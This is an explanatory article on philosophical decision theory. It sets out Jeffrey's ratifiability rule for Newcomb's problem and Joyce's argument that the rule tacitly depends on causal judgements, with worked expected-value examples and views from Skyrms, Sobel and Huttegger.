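# Joyce's critique of Jeffrey's ratifiability rule for Newcomb's problem

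## How Jeffrey's 1983 rule makes evidential decision theory take both boxes

Ratifiability is a condition on rational choice that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced into decision theory, the study of what an agent should do given her beliefs and desires. Under his rule, you should perform only an act that you would still rate best once you had decided on it. Jeffrey published the rule in 1983 as an amendment to his own theory, now called evidential decision theory (EDT), because that theory seemed to recommend the wrong choice in a puzzle known as Newcomb's problem. He hoped to correct this without mentioning causes. James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan who defends the rival causal decision theory (CDT), argues that Jeffrey did not succeed, because the rule gives Jeffrey's answer only for someone who has already made the causal judgements he wanted to avoid.

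### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. You face two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take only the opaque box (act A1) or both boxes (act A2). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. If the predictor forecast that you would take only the opaque box, that box now holds $1,000,000 (state M). Otherwise, it is empty (state E). You know all of this, and nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box.

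| | M: the million is there | E: the opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| A1: take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A2: take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column. One act dominates another when it does better in every possible state, and under the dominance principle, as Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* states it, a rational agent prefers the dominating act. This seems to give a simple argument for taking both boxes.

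Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study because he thinks the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. Suppose passing is worth 100 to him, the effort of studying is worth −10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8. Then studying has an expected value of 70 and not studying has an expected value of 30, even though not studying dominates.

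Jeffrey's theory catches the student's mistake by weighting each outcome by the probability of the state *given the act*. The result is the act's desirability, V:

V(A) = P(M given A) × (value of A with M) + P(E given A) × (value of A with E)

EDT says to choose the act with the highest V. The student uses his ordinary conditional probabilities to calculate V, and needs no separate opinion about whether studying *causes* passing.

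In Newcomb's problem the same formula turns against dominance. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Then:

V(A1) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(A2) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one box by a huge margin, and it would still do so if the predictor were much less reliable. Subtracting the second line from the first, with the probabilities left as variables, shows that the V of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by $1,000,000 times the evidential gap, P(M given A1) minus P(M given A2), less $1,000. One-boxing therefore wins as soon as the gap exceeds 0.001. Jeffrey makes this point in his online chapter *Decision*, where he calls the predictor's great reliability a red herring. A predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time is good enough.

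CDT uses a different average. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave the two quantities their letters in 1978, took V to measure an act's value as news and U to measure how effective it is in getting the agent what she wants. In a case like this one, where your act has no influence on the state, U weights the outcomes by the plain probability of each state. Write *p* for your probability that the million is there:

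U(A1) = *p* × $1,000,000

U(A2) = *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = U(A1) + $1,000

The more likely you think you are to take one box, the higher your value for *p* may well be, and the better both acts look. But taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*. U therefore ranks the acts as dominance does here. It does not support the lazy student's reasoning, because he can influence whether he passes. Using U thus requires a causal judgement about which states an agent can influence.

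Philosophers still disagree about which answer is right. One-boxers point out that people who take one box generally end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the set-up rewards irrationality, because once the predictor has acted, anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind is $1,000 worse off than she could have been.

### A repair without causes

By the early 1980s Jeffrey had come to side with the two-boxers. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990), examples like Newcomb's problem, where an act is evidence about a state that it cannot affect, convinced him that the act with the highest V is not always the one to choose. In passages quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986), Jeffrey describes the troublesome cases as ones in which agents see their decisions as "merely symptomatic" of conditions they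 would promote or prevent if they could. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is a symptom of the million's being there but does not cause it to be there.

The obvious remedy was to replace V with U, but Jeffrey did not want to do that. His 1965 book, *The Logic of Decision*, has a section in its tenth chapter titled "Our Theory Is Noncausal", and he regarded doing without causal notions as a virtue. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, describes his position fairly. Jeffrey accepted that a theory of choice must take an agent's causal beliefs into account, but he thought it should be able to analyse those beliefs in terms of ordinary conditional probabilities. A theory that starts from "this act would bring about that state" leaves them unanalysed.

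Unlike many decision theorists, Jeffrey assigns probabilities to acts. The older framework of the statistician Leonard Savage assigns them only to states of the world. Jeffrey treats acts as propositions that the agent can make true, so an agent in his system can have opinions about what she is going to do. His new rule uses this, along with her ability to suppose that she will perform an act and ask how things look on that supposition.

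### Deciding and doing

Jeffrey set out the rule in section 1.7 of the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). An option is ratifiable if it is at least as desirable as every alternative "on the hypothesis that that option will finally be chosen". Ratificationism is the doctrine that ratifiable options are the ones worth choosing. Jeffrey also offered what he called a romantic version: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

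He left the matter at roughly that level of precision. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, observes that Jeffrey gave no formal definition, and later writers have supplied more than one. Sobel's version stays close to the 1983 text. Let D1 be the final decision to take one box and D2 the final decision to take both. Taking one box is ratifiable if and only if

V(A1 given D1) ≥ V(A2 given D1)

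and taking both is ratifiable if and only if V(A2 given D2) ≥ V(A1 given D2). Each of these quantities is an ordinary desirability, worked out after the agent has added the supposed decision to her beliefs. The probability of M that goes into V(A2 given D1), for example, is P(M given A2 and D1).

That last expression is the probability of the million given that you decide to take one box and then take both. The rule needs this probability, perverse as it sounds. If Jeffrey had instead asked you to suppose that you *perform* A1, A2 would have probability zero, so the probability of M given A2 would be undefined and you could not compare the desirabilities of the two acts. Skyrms makes the same point about the moment of action, when the act you are doing has probability one and the desirabilities of its rivals are undefined. Supposing only that you have decided avoids this problem, because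 you can be certain that you have decided on one box and still give some tiny probability to taking both.

Jeffrey gives examples of how a prisoner might fail to act on a final decision about whether to confess. Death or a cerebral haemorrhage might stop him from confessing after he has decided to, and a secret dose of sodium pentothal might make him confess after he has decided not to. A change of mind does not count, since the supposition concerns the *final* decision. Sobel notes that this adds one new basic notion to the theory, that of decisions as distinct from acts and prior to them. On the face of it, the theory still uses no causal notions.

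### The rule at work

Applying the rule to Newcomb's problem takes one further assumption, and the whole argument rests on it. The assumption is that your decision screens off your act from the prediction: once you take your decision as given, what you then actually do carries no further information about what is in the opaque box. In symbols,

P(M given A1 and D1) = P(M given A2 and D1)

P(M given A1 and D2) = P(M given A2 and D2)

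Suppose also that you are nearly certain to do whatever you decide. Then the predictor, which predicts 99% of acts correctly, also predicts about 99% of decisions correctly, so the probability of M is about 0.99 given D1 and 0.01 given D2.

Start with the decision to take one box. Given D1, the million is almost certainly there, and by the screening assumption it is just as likely to be there if your hand somehow strays to the second box:

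V(A1 given D1) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

V(A2 given D1) = 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

Having decided on one box, you would rate taking both more highly. One-boxing is not ratifiable. Now suppose D2, on which the million is almost certainly missing:

V(A1 given D2) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

V(A2 given D2) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Once you have decided to take both boxes, you would still rate taking both above taking one, so two-boxing is ratifiable. It is the only ratifiable option, so following the rule means taking both boxes.

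| Supposed decision | V of taking one box | V of taking both | Is the decision ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: one box | $990,000 | $991,000 | No |
| D2: both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 | Yes |

The table also shows how the new rule can disagree with the old one when both use V. Someone who simply maximises V compares the top left figure with the bottom right, $990,000 with $11,000, because an agent who takes one box has almost certainly decided to, and likewise for both. Those two figures belong to different decisions, and so to different opinions about what is in the box. Jeffrey's rule compares figures only within a row, where the probability of M is the same for both acts and taking both boxes is therefore better by dominance. The 99% does not affect this result, because taking both comes out $1,000 ahead whatever the probability of M in the row, as it does under U. The calculation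 still uses only conditional probabilities and sums of money.

An agent who follows Jeffrey's rule takes both boxes and expects $11,000, knowing that she would have expected $990,000 if she had decided to take only one. Under Jeffrey's rule, that difference is not a reason to take one box, and causal decision theorists agree.

Jeffrey's own illustration, the prisoner's dilemma, makes the assumption explicit. In the version that Sobel reproduces, two prisoners each serve four years if both confess and one year if neither does; if only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each takes his own choice as a strong clue to the other's. A prisoner who maximises V therefore stays silent, since he will probably serve one year if he is silent and four if he confesses. Jeffrey then stipulates that, whichever decision a prisoner supposes himself to have made, he treats what he goes on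 to do as "predictively irrelevant" to what the other man does. If he supposes that he has decided to confess, the other has almost certainly confessed too, so he would serve four years by confessing and ten by staying silent. If he supposes that he has decided to stay silent, the other is almost certainly silent, so he would go free by confessing and serve a year by staying silent. He does better by confessing in both cases, so only confession is ratifiable.

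Ellery Eells also defended two-boxing on evidential grounds, using a related argument called the "metatickle" defence. As Huttegger explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Eells assumed that the common cause of the prediction and the choice can move a rational agent only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows those beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her act. Her knowledge of her own reasons therefore screens off the act from the prediction, as the final decision does in Jeffrey's account, and Eells can keep the rule of maximising V unchanged.

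The usual description of Newcomb's problem doesn't guarantee Jeffrey's version of the assumption, but the kind of accident that could separate a decision from an act supports it. A predictor presumably works from your character or your habits of reasoning, and a haemorrhage halfway to the table is no evidence of what the predictor concluded from those. Sobel, who rejects ratificationism, concedes in discussing a different example that it would not be easy to tell a story in which such mishaps were evidence about the state of the world.

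The assumption does not have to hold exactly, but it must come very close. With these payoffs, the $1,000 advantage holds only if the evidential gap remaining *after* the decision is below 0.001, the same threshold as before. A predictor who could foresee slips as well as decisions might easily push the gap above that threshold, and Joyce's objection concerns what an agent must already believe about causes to rule this out.

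## Joyce's argument that the rule depends on causal judgements

### The prisoner and the clone

Jeffrey himself reported a case in which the screening assumption fails, suggested by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in the same 1983 edition that introduced the rule. You are in the prisoner's dilemma again, but the other prisoner is your clone, and anything that would keep you from carrying out your decision would probably have the same effect on the clone.

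Suppose your final decision is to confess. If you go through with it, the clone has almost certainly confessed too, and you will serve four years. If something stops you, it has almost certainly stopped the clone too, and you will serve one. So once you have decided to confess, you would rate silence more highly, which means confession is not ratifiable. By the same reasoning, silence is ratifiable. Sobel reports that Jeffrey was nevertheless sure that the prisoner ought to confess.

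Newcomb's problem goes the same way if the predictor can foresee slips. Imagine a predictor who has examined your motor nerves as well as your character, and who is right 99% of the time about what your hands will do, whatever you have decided. The probability of M is then 0.99 given A1 and 0.01 given A2, and adding D1 or D2 to the condition changes neither figure. Each act therefore keeps the V it had before you supposed any decision:

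| Supposed decision | V of taking one box | V of taking both | Is the decision ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: one box | $990,000 | $11,000 | Yes |
| D2: both boxes | $990,000 | $11,000 | No |

The rule now recommends one box. The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good at foreseeing slips, because it is enough that, after the decision, the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher with one box than with both. Suppose that after D1 this probability is 0.99 if you follow through and 0.98 if you slip. One box is then worth $990,000 and both are worth $981,000, so one-boxing is ratifiable. The gaps after D1 and D2 can also differ. If only the gap after D1 is above the threshold, both decisions are ratifiable, and if only the gap after D2 is above it, neither is.

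Jeffrey called van Fraassen's version "more plausible" than his own. Sobel doubts this. A change of mind does not count as a slip, and it is hard to believe that a haemorrhage would strike you if and only if it struck the other prisoner. But Sobel thinks the mere possibility of such a case is enough to refute the rule, and he seems to be right, since the rule is supposed to say what rational choice consists in. Skyrms points out more generally that if an agent is still not certain what she will do when she finishes deliberating, a Newcomb-style correlation can easily survive.

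### Where the causal judgement comes in

Joyce concludes that Jeffrey's own worries about ratificationism were not compelling, but that valid ratificationist arguments still presuppose causal decision theory.

Both conclusions fit Joyce's (1999) diagnosis of EDT in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. In the fourth chapter, *Evidential Decision Theory*, he thinks Jeffrey's agents evaluate their acts from the wrong standpoint, though he finds nothing wrong with the constraints Jeffrey puts on rational desire. In the fifth chapter, *Causal Decision Theory*, he argues that rational agents choose acts for their efficacy, not their "auspiciousness", and so will do what brings about good results even when doing it is bad news.

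One can argue for Joyce's claim that the rule presupposes causal judgements with a comparison he does not make himself, between the clone version of Newcomb's problem and a lazy student who has a 0.8 chance of passing if he studies and a 0.3 chance if he doesn't. Suppose the student has decided not to study. If he ended up studying anyway, his chance of passing would still be 0.8. The evidential gap of 0.5 between studying and not studying therefore remains after the decision. Studying is worth 70 and not studying 30, so the rule correctly makes the decision not to study unratifiable. In the clone version of Newcomb's problem, a gap also remains after the decision, and the rule treats it the same way, which leads to taking one box.

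Anyone who thinks that the student should study and that you should take both boxes has to treat these two gaps differently. The student's gap exists because studying helps him pass. Yours exists because the state of your nerves affected both the prediction and how your hands moved. The difference is causal, and the probabilities in Jeffrey's rule do not reflect it. The rule recommends taking both boxes only when the second kind of gap happens to have closed. To know in advance whether it has closed, an agent must ask how the predictor works, and whether anything that could come between her decision and her act could also have influenced the prediction.

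A defender of Jeffrey could answer, correctly, that the rule's calculation uses only conditional probabilities, wherever the agent got them. An agent with the right probabilities and no opinion about causes would take both boxes. But she would have no reason to expect the rule to lead her to choose well. If she came to think it slightly more likely that the predictor had foreseen slips, enough to push the gap over 0.001, the rule would require her to leave $1,000 behind, even though what she could bring about would be the same as before.

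A better answer is to take as given the condition of your motor nerves as well as your decision. Your act then again carries no further information about the prediction, and taking both boxes is ratifiable. But you need a way to decide which facts to take as given. If the student takes as given how much he will know in the exam, his act also carries no further information about whether he will pass, and studying looks like 10 units of wasted effort. He should not take his knowledge as given, because studying is how he would acquire it, whereas nothing you do now affects what the predictor found in your nerves. Both facts screen off the act equally well, so deciding which to take as given requires a causal judgement.

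Jeffrey hoped that causal judgements were a complicated kind of conditional probability, and none of this proves him wrong. If he were right, a rule that relied on causal judgements would do little damage to his position. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce denies that causal beliefs can be analysed as conditional probabilities about propositions with no causal content, but he says that he is stating this view without arguing for it. The examples support him only by showing that probabilities given an act and a decision are not enough.

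On the most natural reconstruction of Jeffrey's worries, the clone case counts against measuring ratifiability by V, but not against the idea of ratifiability itself. Joyce (2009) gives his own version in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, calling an act causally ratifiable when it has the highest U on the supposition that the agent has irrevocably chosen it. The clone case poses no problem for this definition, as one can see from the very similar definition that Skyrms worked out in 1990.

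### Skyrms's definition

Skyrms supposes the act itself, where Sobel's version of the rule supposes the decision. He first defines the causal expected utility of one act on the supposition of another:

U(B given A) = the sum, over all states K, of P(K given A) × (value of B with K)

An act A is ratifiable if and only if U(A given A) is at least as great as U(B given A) for every alternative B. The agent supposes A and judges how likely the states are on that supposition. She then works out what each act would be worth if the states were that likely, so she never needs the probability of M given that she takes one box and also takes both.

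In Newcomb's problem, the probability of the million is 0.99 given A1 and 0.01 given A2. Skyrms's definition therefore gives the same four figures as Jeffrey's rule with screening, and again only two-boxing is ratifiable. But Skyrms does not have to assume screening. His definition uses only P(M given A1) and P(M given A2), which do not change when the predictor foresees slips, so two-boxing is ratifiable in the clone case too.

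The definition achieves this because causal judgements are already built into it, as Skyrms himself says. To apply it, an agent must first identify her acts, which are the propositions she can make true at will, and Skyrms counts this as a causal judgement. She must then identify a set of states that she cannot influence and that, together with her acts, determine what she gets.

A different choice of states shows how much depends on this. Let the states be "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Together with your act, they settle your payoff just as M and E do, and they are even probabilistically independent of what you do, since the predictor is right 99% of the time either way. Now the same formula gives:

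U(A1 given A1) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

U(A2 given A1) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The figures are the same given A2, so one-boxing is ratifiable and two-boxing is not. The arithmetic and the probabilities are correct, but you have some influence over these states, which disqualifies them. The forecast has already been made, so your choice determines whether it was right.

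Skyrms defends his definition by arguing that Jeffrey and Eells agree with causal decision theorists about which acts are worth choosing, and so cannot want a definition that disagrees with U. This is a fair point against them, though it judges a definition by whether it gives the causal answer. Ratifiability also probably adds little at this stage. An agent who has sorted her acts from her states in the required way can just choose the act with the highest U, and Skyrms concludes that this is the simplest way to find the right act.

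### Counterfactuals in place of causes

In *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs* (1991), the economist Hyun Song Shin analyses ratifiability without mentioning causes or states outside the agent's influence. Shin gives Jeffrey's notion a formal structure, then shows that a theory of counterfactual beliefs (beliefs about what would happen if things were otherwise) yields the same structure more directly. Shin finds that Bayesian decision theory and CDT coincide, given suitable formalisations and certain restrictions on beliefs.

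An agent who expects to take one box can ask what the opaque box *would* contain if she took both, instead of asking the awkward question about slips. She may reason that the prediction is in the past, so the million would still be there. Or she may reason that the predictor is very reliable and would have foreseen her taking both, so the box would be empty. The English question can be read either way. On the usual theory of counterfactuals, the answer depends on which possible situation is most like the actual one, so we need a measure of likeness. To get two-boxing from this theory, we must count a situation where the prediction is the same but wrong as closer than one where it is different but right. The obvious reason to do so is that the choice does not affect the prediction.

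This suggests that counterfactual beliefs restate the causal judgement. Joyce would agree, since in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* he defines U using the probabilities of conditionals of the form "if I did A, this would happen", and says that this definition brings irreducibly causal notions into the theory of choice. But Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory differs from CDT proper and improves on it. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the two are the same theory, and points out that its earliest versions used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation.

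Jeffrey gains little even if Hedden is right. Jeffrey wanted to use only ordinary conditional probabilities, and the probability that the million would be there if you took both boxes is not one. In the standard problem, someone who expects to take one box may assign 0.99 to the million being there if she were to take both, but only 0.01 to its being there given that she does take both.

### Popcorn

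In an example of Sobel's, unlike the cases so far, screening holds but isn't enough to give the causal answer. You are in a cinema and would love some popcorn, but you are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. You also believe that the word POPCORN!!! flashes on the screen, too briefly for you to notice, if and only if there is popcorn, and that you are suggestible enough to go for popcorn if and only if the signal moves you to. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, but it wouldn't cause there to be any.

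Sobel describes the payoffs only as very good, bad, very bad and so-so. The numbers here are for illustration:

| | There is popcorn | There is none |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the probability of popcorn is 0.02 overall, 0.99 given that you go to the lobby and 0.01 given that you stay in your seat. Then U is −9.6 for going and −0.04 for staying, so by CDT you should stay. V is 9.8 for going and −0.02 for staying, so by EDT you should go.

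Suppose first that each decision fully screens off the act. If you have decided to go, the probability of popcorn is 0.99 whatever you then do, and going beats staying by 9.8 to −1.98. If you have decided to stay, the probability is 0.01 whatever you then do, and staying beats going by −0.02 to −9.8. Both decisions are ratifiable, so you can't use the rule to choose between them. Skyrms's definition gives the same four figures, so it doesn't settle the choice either.

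In Newcomb's problem, the probability of the million in each row did not matter, because taking both boxes dominates. Neither act dominates in the cinema example, so the probability of popcorn matters. Supposing that you have decided to go raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.99.

Sobel's own version is worse for the rule. He thinks it natural to suppose that screening holds after you decide to go but fails after you decide to stay. If you have decided to go, only something like a stroke or a passing truck could stop you, and such accidents have nothing to do with whether there is popcorn. But if you have decided to stay and walk to the lobby anyway, the signal probably made you go. Going is then worth 9.8 even after you decide to stay, so staying is not ratifiable. Under the rule, you should therefore go for popcorn that you are nearly sure isn't there. Sobel considers this a more decisive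 objection than the clone case because its assumptions are so ordinary.

Joyce suspects that nobody would have proposed ratificationism if philosophers had noticed early on that V and U can conflict without dominance. That may be a little harsh on Jeffrey, but the example does limit what a ratificationist argument can establish. When such an argument succeeds, it is a dominance argument in which screening ensures that each state has the same probability whichever act one performs.

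### What Joyce keeps

Joyce rejects Jeffrey's theory as an account of choice, but maintains that any adequate theory of rational action needs an underlying theory of value with precisely the form Jeffrey proposed. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* separates the theory of "pure rationality", which concerns the beliefs and desires a person can rationally hold together, from the theory of what she may do given them. Joyce thinks Jeffrey was right about pure rationality but misapplied his theory of it to action.

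One of his reasons is that V does not depend on how one divides the possibilities. In Newcomb's problem, V is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, whether the states are M and E or "right" and "wrong". U, as Skyrms writes it, gives opposite recommendations for the two divisions. Joyce thinks any reasonable theory of choice must avoid this defect, since people facing real decisions seldom have the ideal set of states laid out for them.

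Joyce's remedy is to keep Jeffrey's formula and change what goes into it. In both EDT and CDT, he says, an agent evaluates each act on the supposition that she performs it, and he credits Jeffrey with being the first to see this explicitly. The theories differ in how she supposes it. In EDT, she supposes the act as if she had learned that she performed it, using ordinary conditional probabilities. In CDT, she asks what would be the case if she performed it. This is called imaging, an operation due to the philosopher David Lewis, which moves the probability of each possible situation to the situation that would have been the case had she performed the act.

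Suppose your probability that the opaque box contains the million is *p*. Imaging on A2 leaves this probability at *p*, because taking both boxes would not remove the million. It also makes the probability that the predictor is right 1 − *p*, since if you take both boxes, the predictor is right only if the opaque box is empty. A2 therefore has the value *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 whether the states describe the box's contents or whether the predictor is right. This is $1,000 more than the value of A1.

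## Jeffrey's retreat from the rule and Joyce's reply

Jeffrey gave up his rule in stages, which he lists in the notes to *Decision*. He writes that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases", citing page 20 of the 1990 printing of *The Logic of Decision*. In papers of 1988 and 1993 he recast the idea in terms of how an agent's opinions change while she deliberates. At that time he still thought that Newcomb's problem was a real decision and that taking both boxes was right. In the online chapter he no longer thinks it is a decision. He compares Newcomb problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs back to its own starting point. Each step looks fine, but "there is no way to make sense of the whole picture". His last book, *Subjective Probability* (Jeffrey 2004), puts Newcomb problems in a supplement at the end of the chapter on choosing.

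### One urn for the choice and the prediction

Under the 1983 rule, you suppose that you have made a final decision. The recast version follows your opinions as they approach that decision. The situation is like drawing from an urn of tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown mix. You draw a ticket to settle how many boxes you take, and the predictor independently draws one to settle the forecast. The mix represents whatever about you shapes both your choice and the forecast. If you draw a "2", the urn probably holds many of them, so the predictor probably drew a "2" as well.

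Let *x* be the proportion of tickets marked "2". At first you have no idea what *x* is, and you spread your opinion evenly from 0 to 1. As you deliberate, your opinion piles up towards one end. If it moves towards two boxes, its density after time *t* is (*t* + 1)*x*^*t*, and averaging over that density gives:

P(A2) = (*t* + 1)/(*t* + 2)

P(E given A2) = (*t* + 2)/(*t* + 3)

P(E given A1) = (*t* + 1)/(*t* + 3)

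(Jeffrey's notes have *t* + 3 in the denominator of the first formula. This must be a slip, because an even spread of opinion at *t* = 0 has to make the probability one half.)

The evidential gap, the difference between the last two lines, is 1/(*t* + 3). It falls from one third when *t* is 0 to 0.001 when *t* is 997. After that, taking both boxes has the higher V.

| Stage of deliberation | P(A2) | P(M given A1) | P(M given A2) | V of one box | V of both |
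|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, *t* = 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | $666,667 | $334,333 |
| Towards both, *t* = 997 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.001 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Towards both, *t* = 1,997 | 0.9995 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Towards one, *t* = 1,997 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 0.999 | $999,500 | $1,000,000 |

Jeffrey suggests measuring *t* in thousandths of a minute, so that you come round to two boxes after about a minute's thought. The last row shows the same thing happening at the other end, where someone almost certain that she will take one box would by then rather take both. Jeffrey now reaches the old verdict on one-boxing without asking what you should expect if you decided one thing and did another.

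The independence of the draws now plays the role that the screening assumption played before. If some accident could disturb your draw and the predictor's in the same way, as in the clone case, the gap might remain however sure you became about the mix. Jeffrey notes another exception, a perfect predictor, which requires an urn with only one kind of ticket. The gap then stays at 1, and taking one box has the higher V right up to the moment of decision. He found such an urn "very hard to swallow as a real possibility".

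### Whether deliberation brings V and U together

Skyrms also uses perfect prediction to show that Jeffrey's result doesn't generalise. He accepts that V and U can agree, as the agent nears her decision, in special cases like the one Jeffrey described in 1988. But he proves that no reasonable model of deliberation would make them agree from every starting point. To count as reasonable, a model must be coherent, meaning that nobody can use the agent's changing opinions to sell her a set of bets on which she is sure to lose. The probabilities of the states given the acts must also change continuously, so that agreement can't appear suddenly at the last moment.

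His proof uses a "nice demon", who predicts which of two acts you will perform and arranges a reward for you if the prediction is right:

| | Demon predicted Act 1 | Demon predicted Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 2 |

You start out 0.9 sure that you will perform Act 1 and that the demon predicted it, and 0.1 sure of the same for Act 2. You give a wrong prediction zero probability, and coherence requires you to keep it there. If you later raised it, a bettor could first get a ticket from you for free that pays $1 if the demon is wrong, then sell it back to you once you thought it was worth something. So each act remains a perfect sign of the matching prediction, and V stays at 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2.

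If you settle on Act 1, you are certain that the demon predicted Act 1, so U is 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2. V ranks them in the opposite order. If you settle on Act 2, U and V rank the acts the same way, but Act 1 has a value of 1 under V and 0 under U.

Skyrms concedes that this may not be decisive, since a defender could say that the right kind of rational agent would never start with such opinions. Jeffrey's remark about the urn is such a defence. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of agreement, but it doesn't settle what happens with a predictor who is merely very good.

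An older argument by Skyrms, which Huttegger reconstructs, covers that case. It assumes that you become more confident of performing whichever act currently has the higher V. In the urn case, V favours one box by more than $330,000 at even odds, so you drift towards one box. The gap shrinks as you grow surer. When your probability of taking one box reaches 998/999, the gap is exactly 0.001, so the acts tie and the drift stops. If you became any surer, taking both would have the higher V and you would drift back. Skyrms describes the agent as "almost sure that one box is the way to go", but she always has some doubt. You would end up certain of taking both boxes only if you started more than 998/999 sure of it.

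Huttegger thinks this agent stops too early. At the tie, her act still carries information about the opaque box, so she has something left to learn. In his model, the gap between P(M given A1) and P(M given A2) closes as she learns about her own beliefs and desires, and doesn't depend on how sure she is of what she will do. The two probabilities move towards each other until they are equal, and then stay equal. With starting values of 0.99 and 0.01, she drifts towards one box at first. If the probabilities approach each other symmetrically, the acts tie at 0.5005 and 0.4995, but she keeps reflecting and the gap narrows further. Taking both boxes then has the higher V, her drift reverses, and she ends up certain that she will take both. The symmetrical version leaves her with even odds on the million, which Huttegger regards as an artefact. When he lets the two probabilities vary separately,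 she still ends up taking both, and can become sure that the opaque box is empty.

The model improves on Jeffrey's rule in one respect. An agent who takes her own attitudes as given does so because she has learned what they are, so she doesn't have to choose which facts to hold fixed. But reflection has to bring the gap below 0.001, and Huttegger grants that it may not, because the predictor may know something about how she chooses that she cannot discover by thinking. Huttegger therefore limits the reconciliation mainly to agents who act "with integrity", whose choices depend only on their beliefs, their desires and a decision rule they accept. David Lewis had objected to Eells that decision theory should also guide people who fall short of this. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the two theories at their best, which is a reasonable aim. Still, an agent who merely suspects that the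 predictor has found a hidden quirk in her may go back to taking one box, even though the quirk has no more influence on the money than her reasons do.

### Too much information for a decision

Jeffrey's final position makes reconciliation unnecessary. He says that if Newcomb problems are "bogus" as decision problems, then in genuine decision problems V stays constant throughout deliberation and is an adequate guide. He could then return to his 1965 theory without a ratifiability rule.

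He argues that a Newcomb problem tells the agent too much. Write *p* for P(E given A2), *p′* for P(E given A1), and *q* for P(A2 given E). The probability that you take both boxes and the opaque box is empty is *p* × P(A2). The probability that you take one box and it is empty is *p′* × P(A1). The ratio of the first to the second must equal *q*/(1 − *q*), so

P(A2)/P(A1) = *qp′*/((1 − *q*)*p*)

Suppose that 99% of two-boxers find the opaque box empty, that 1% of one-boxers do, and that 99% of people who face an empty box take both. The formula then gives odds of (0.99 × 0.01)/(0.01 × 0.99) = 1 for taking both boxes. So your probability of taking both is one half before you deliberate, and it can't rise towards 1 unless one of the three figures changes.

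In an ordinary decision, *q* is not fixed in advance and can change as the agent becomes more or less sure of what he will do. Suppose the lazy student has a 0.8 chance of passing if he studies and a 0.3 chance if he doesn't. If he thinks he is as likely to study as not, the probability that he studied, given that he passes, is about 0.73. If he becomes 90% sure that he will study, it rises to 0.96.

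But nobody has to tell the agent the value of *q* in Newcomb's problem either. The usual story gives the predictor's success rates with one-boxers and two-boxers, which fix *p* and *p′* but not *q*. If she is 90% sure that she will take both boxes, *q* is 0.999. The formula causes trouble only if she also keeps *q* at 0.99.

Jeffrey has a deeper reason, based on an account of causal belief that he credits to Frank Arntzenius. To treat studying as promoting a pass, the student must think a pass more likely if he studies, and both of his conditional probabilities must stay constant while his probability of studying varies. Jeffrey thinks that in Newcomb's problem the probabilities conditional on some underlying state, such as the mix in the urn, stay constant, while those conditional on the acts shift. This is his best answer to the charge that his theory has to presuppose causal judgements.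 It distinguishes the gap between the student's conditional probabilities from the gap in Newcomb's problem, which the 1983 rule could not do, and it uses only probabilities and how the agent expects them to change.

Jeffrey's main example is a smoker who believes that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but that a bad variant of some gene promotes both. The statistician R. A. Fisher took this hypothesis seriously in the 1950s. Jeffrey supposes that a smoker with the bad variant has a 0.9 probability of continuing to smoke and a 0.2 probability of cancer. With the good variant, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. The smoker thinks she has a 0.3 probability of carrying the bad variant.

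Her probability of continuing is therefore 0.62, and her probability of cancer is 0.093 if she continues and 0.025 if she quits. On Jeffrey's scale, V is 1.8 higher for quitting. Yet continuing would be better by 4.2 if she learned that she had the bad variant, and by 4.96 if she learned that she had the good one. This is because she enjoys smoking and, once she knows her variant, smoking gives her no further evidence about cancer.

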